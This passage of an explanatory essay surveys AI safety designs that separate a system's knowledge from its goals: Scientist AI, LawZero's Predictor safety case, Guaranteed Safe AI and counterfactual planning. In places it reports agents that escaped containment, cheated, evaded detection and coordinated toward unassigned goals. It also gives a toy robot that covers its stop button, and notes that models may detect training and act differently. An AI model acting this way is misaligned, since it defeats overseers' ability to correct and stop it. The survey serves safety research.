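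The drawback is that the planner can use only what is on the list. If the designers left out which way a pedestrian is looking, the planner can't use it to predict whether he is about to step into the road. An end-to-end system can pass on any detail that helps it drive, but engineers may have trouble finding out why it made a mistake. Tesla moved to this approach in 2024. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

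Some developers now combine the two approaches. In a technical description from December 2025, Waymo said it trains its driving model end to end and passes learned vectors between the components. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check the car's behavior while it drives and to run simulations. These lists are closer to a short-term belief state than to a lasting knowledge base, but engineers can inspect them.

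Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) instead writes out its reasoning in words along with the planned path. Nvidia had to train it specifically to make the words and the path agree, so the written reasons may not reliably describe what the car will do, and changing them may not correct its driving.

Crash data from public roads do not show which design is safer. A 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human and found substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas. But Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, so a difference between the companies' crash rates could come from the sensors or maps rather than from how they divide up the software. A developer would have to run both designs on the same cars in the same streets to isolate the effect of the software.

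## AI safety proposals built on the separation

Some AI safety researchers want to separate what a system knows from what it tries to achieve, even if this does not make the system more accurate. A delivery robot rewarded in training for every parcel it delivers may learn to avoid the guard who can switch it off. A program that only estimates how likely door C is to be open gains nothing by avoiding the guard, and people can still use its estimates to plan the robot's route.

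AI agents have already misbehaved in ways that worry these researchers. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. They argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, a wide range of possible actions, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Scientist AI should be highly intelligent but have no goals, and all it can do is answer questions with probabilities. It has two parts:

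- The world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights them with the scoring formula from the section on learners.
- The inference machine, a neural network of the kind described in the section on reasoners, takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right.

If someone asks whether door C will be open at 18:45, the inference machine returns a probability of 0.8 and does not recommend a route. That probability applies to the statement, however it is worded. An ordinary language model predicts words, so it has to divide its probability between wordings such as "door C is open" and "you can get through C".

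Goals might still develop by accident, so Bengio and colleagues add several precautions:

- The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.
- A question can stipulate that nobody will see the answer. The system then has to predict a world that its answer cannot influence.
- Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose the answer with the most useful effects. Questions with impossible premises are an exception, since any answer to them is equally valid, and the system should reject them.
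- Theories with hidden instructions are longer, and ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable.

The last precaution works only if the instructions do not help explain the data. Much of the data comes from people with agendas, and a good theory has to describe those agendas. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system can describe an agenda without adopting it.

Under the proposal, scientists would use the system to choose the experiments whose results would most reduce the uncertainty between theories. It could also serve as a guardrail, a program that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. Suppose a building has the rule "keep the exits clear", and a delivery robot is about to wait beside an exit for two minutes. If there is a 30% probability that the rule forbids this, a guardrail with a 5% limit on the probability of breaking a rule would block the action.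 A system that considered only the most likely interpretation of the rule would allow it.

### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

A network that learns to predict text learns what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI should treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the truth of the claim as one possible reason they wrote it. This helps with the joke sign on door C, because the observation is that a sign on C reads "closed for repairs", while whether C is closed for repairs remains unknown.

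Suppose C is closed for repairs on 2% of days. A sign is up 90% of the time when C is closed, and a joker puts one up 1% of the time when it is not. Seeing the sign raises the probability that C is closed from 2% to about 65%. The robot then pushes the door, which opens 5% of the time when C is closed and 95% of the time when it is not. If the door opens, the probability falls to about 9%. The robot keeps the sign on record as something that somebody wrote.

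Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this step contextualization. It records direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a communication act with its source and date. This task belongs to the learner, and its output includes the provenance that many agent memories lack. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

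Few of the records outside mathematics and science will be direct facts, so the system might learn that "X is true" means little more than "people say X". To prevent this, training must include the truth of X among the possible explanations whenever a record shows somebody claiming X. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the literal meaning of "X is true" because one fact can explain many records. If door C is closed, that explains the sign, a guard's email and the absence of footprints. They present this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system gives the same answer when a question is reworded or translated.

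### LawZero's safety case

The 2026 paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025. The paper gives a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated conditions, for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor estimates probabilities either directly or with a second network, the Explainer, which generates relevant statements. For the question about door C, the Explainer might generate "builders are working by C tonight". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.1, and gives C a 0.2 chance of being open with builders there and 0.9 without them, the probability that C is open is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83.

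Ordinary code, called the scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and controls how its answers are used. Any goals belong in this code, where people can audit them. The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much.

#### Consequence invariance

Training may penalize the Predictor for giving a wrong probability, but never for what happens when people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this rule consequence invariance. It also restricts developers, so a company that tried three versions on its customers and kept the most popular one would break it. Developers may still record what happened after a release and use it as data for a later training run.

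The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose staff see its forecast probability q that the corridor by C will be crowded, and some stay away, so the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6q. The only forecast that stays correct after people have read it is 0.5. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several answers may be correct. The scaffold then chooses among them by a written rule, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm, instead of leaving the choice to the Predictor.

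The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any way of relabeling future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after the relabeling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here Q is the predictor, x is the context, y is the statement and σ is the relabeling. In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Any forecast that gives an upward move a probability between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the number to +5 by forecasting "probably up" whenever the number is below 5. But a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 70% up at +3 must forecast 70% down at −3, so it can't push the number toward +5 from both places.

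The same predictor could satisfy the definition and still steer the number toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition also gives no protection where no suitable symmetry exists. An ideal Bayesian predictor satisfies the definition, but a partly trained one may not. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to have this property, which they concede is hard to certify by testing a system from outside.

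#### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Training without a reward for consequences could still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many coordinated wrong answers, such as helping an AI system escape human oversight. They group all possible Predictors by training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

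probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, when the network's weights are random, some share of the Predictors at each level of loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long because the assumptions already contain most of the argument. To suggest how small R might be, the paper uses the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

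But the mistakes may have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million treats flattery as harmless, and this causes all 10,000 mistakes, then R is at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They also require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, so a widespread blind spot should increase the loss. This defense is reasonable, but a narrow blind spot might barely affect the loss.

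C is just as uncertain. Training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors, but the features it does select for might be more common among them. Nobody can currently calculate either number for a real system.

#### Other assumptions, limits and tests

The safety case also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the outcome, and that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were ideal. The second assumption is hard to meet because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 or more. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, so the guardrail blocks it. But ten answers that add 0.4 each would all pass, and if their effects accumulate, they raise the probability from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, but do not specify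 how to divide it among individual answers.

The argument does not cover misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, several Predictors that interact, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper also defines danger relative to what the data support. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that labels it safe does not count as dangerous.

The paper suggests trying to disprove the argument by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not show that R is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which summarizes the safety case, says that the paper proposes experiments, and reports no results.

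One study on LawZero's research page bears on the problem indirectly. Language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence they had been reading when researchers disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish dropout, a disturbance that developers have used in training, from random noise. A model might therefore be able to notice when it is in training and behave differently. The study used ordinary language models, so it doesn't test the Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes LawZero's system as still under construction.

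### Guaranteed Safe AI

LawZero's argument concerns how training shapes a predictor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, takes a different approach. It proposes checking an AI system's behavior against three separate components, without requiring the system itself to be readable.

| Component | What it does | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
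| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world | How the doors, the robot and people in the corridors move |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The robot never blocks a fire exit for more than ten seconds |
| Verifier | Produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on how often it fails | The chance of a violation in one shift is below 1 in 10,000 |

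A proof can be hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system could therefore write a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. People would need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the network that wrote the plan.

For a tiny building, the verifier can try every case. A large building has too many cases to try individually, so the verifier has to reason about groups of them. It also has to allow for errors in the world model. If the model leaves out people in wheelchairs, the robot may trap someone even if the proof is valid.

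Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help produce plans with proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy and healthcare. A usable world model is more plausible in these areas because they are narrower than the open-ended world a general assistant deals with.

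### Separating the store, the planning model or the concepts

Eric Drexler proposed a separate store of knowledge in his 2021 report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines*. A QNR, or quasilinguistic neural representation, is a graph whose parts contain vectors. The links give it a structure somewhat like that of a sentence, while the vectors can express finer differences in meaning than words can. AI systems would read from and add to large shared collections of these graphs. Developers could then inspect the knowledge, give a system only what it needs for its task, and update the store without retraining every system that uses it.

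For the robot, a person might be able to see that an entry links door A to the evening, but not exactly what the vectors add. Drexler's stores would be easier to inspect than a network's weights but harder to inspect than plain text. The vectors could also have the leakage problem of concept bottleneck models.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) separates the model an agent learns from the one it plans with. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can. Its designers specify a change to a copy of that model, and the agent chooses the action that would be best if the changed copy were accurate.

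Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery, and a guard presses its stop button on 20% of trips. The robot can prevent this by covering the button, but loses 1 point for doing so. In the changed copy, pressing the button has no effect.

| | Leave the button alone | Cover the button |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the accurate model | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Planning with the changed copy | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

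The robot covers the button when it uses the accurate model but leaves the button alone when it uses the changed copy. The real button still works. The designers have removed the reason to interfere by editing one part of the model, without changing the robot's goal.

The robot also has no reason to protect the button. If the button's cable lies across the shortest route, the robot may drive over it, because breaking the button has no downside in the changed copy. The designers would have to add a separate rule against damaging it. They also have to find the button in the learned model, which is easy if the model has an entry for it. In a network like MuZero's, however, the button's effects may be spread over many unlabeled numbers.

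The online forum LessWrong has hosted two related proposals. In 2023 Brendon Wong argued for safety-first architectures, in which developers choose an agent's structure for its safety and use language models as components. Such an agent can keep its memory and plans as text outside the model, where people can check them. Much of this is possible with today's models. The approach's weak point is that this text may not control what the model does. Zhao and colleagues found that strings of symbols worked about as well as an agent's stored lessons.

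Thane Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), expects the separation to arise without anyone designing it. He argues that a capable AI system will develop a world model that many of its other parts have to use, so the model should have a consistent format that researchers can learn to read. They could then look for concepts such as "human" or "harm" and use them to specify what the system should do. In 2025 he proposed building a readable world model without an agent. MuZero gives a reason to doubt his argument, because all its parts share a world model that people can't read. A system with a much broader range of tasks might need a more orderly model, but nobody has shown this yet.

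### Objections and replies

A predictor without goals can become part of an agent that has them. A program can query the predictor for the action most likely to get a parcel delivered, carry it out, add the result to the next query and repeat. This is close to the TELL and ASK loop of a knowledge-based agent. Bengio and colleagues raised the problem themselves in 2025 and noted that somebody could create such an agent unintentionally. They would have a guardrail check each query or answer, and they look to laws and treaties to deal with people who remove it. The loop's goal would at least be in code that people can read, but the safety case does not cover agents of this kind. LawZero says its current research is directed at such agents.

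A second objection is that people cannot follow the inference machine's reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues accept that its quick answers will usually be uninterpretable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but catches a spilling glass by intuition. They propose letting people ask for reasons, and then for the reasons behind those reasons. In the 2026 design, the Explainer's statements are part of the calculation, as the builders were in the example of door C, so they affect the answer, unlike an explanation that a model writes afterward. Each step still depends on a probability from the network, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. They argue that such beliefs would be dangerous only if they led to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, so the argument again depends on whether R and C are small.

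The world model may also be too large to check. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to models and not to the world, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to prove much about something as complex as a human body. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that a proof needs only the parts of the world that affect the specification, and that a cautious model can allow for unknown details. To show that the robot stops within a meter, for instance, the model needs the robot's top speed and weakest braking, but not the identities of the people nearby. This approach works well for physical limits but less well for harms such as manipulation, where it is unclear which details can be left out.

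Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it averages over theories and does not need a single verified one. People would still have to judge whether its probabilities are accurate for rare disasters, for which there is little data.

Even a complete and correct list of a system's beliefs does not reveal its goals. Two robots could have the same knowledge base, while one delivers parcels and the other hides them. Each proposal therefore has to deal with goals separately. In Holtman's proposal, the designers set the agent's goal themselves. The verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI checks what the system does regardless of its goal, and LawZero tries to train a predictor that has no goal. Ruthenis hopes that a readable world model will provide the concepts people need to express a goal. Only the verifier's check would still work if the system had a goal that nobody knew about, and only if the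 specification covered the resulting harm.

Finally, companies may not adopt a system that is slower or weaker than its competitors. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's acknowledgment that most leading laboratories, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, still favor autonomous agents. He replies, in part, that companies could keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a guardrail. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so this option also needs a very capable system.

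Building the full design would be expensive because it does not start from an existing language model, which might already have picked up human drives. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle do everything a language model does with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. In the short term they would fine-tune an existing model as a guardrail, which is cheaper but gives weaker assurances. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models.
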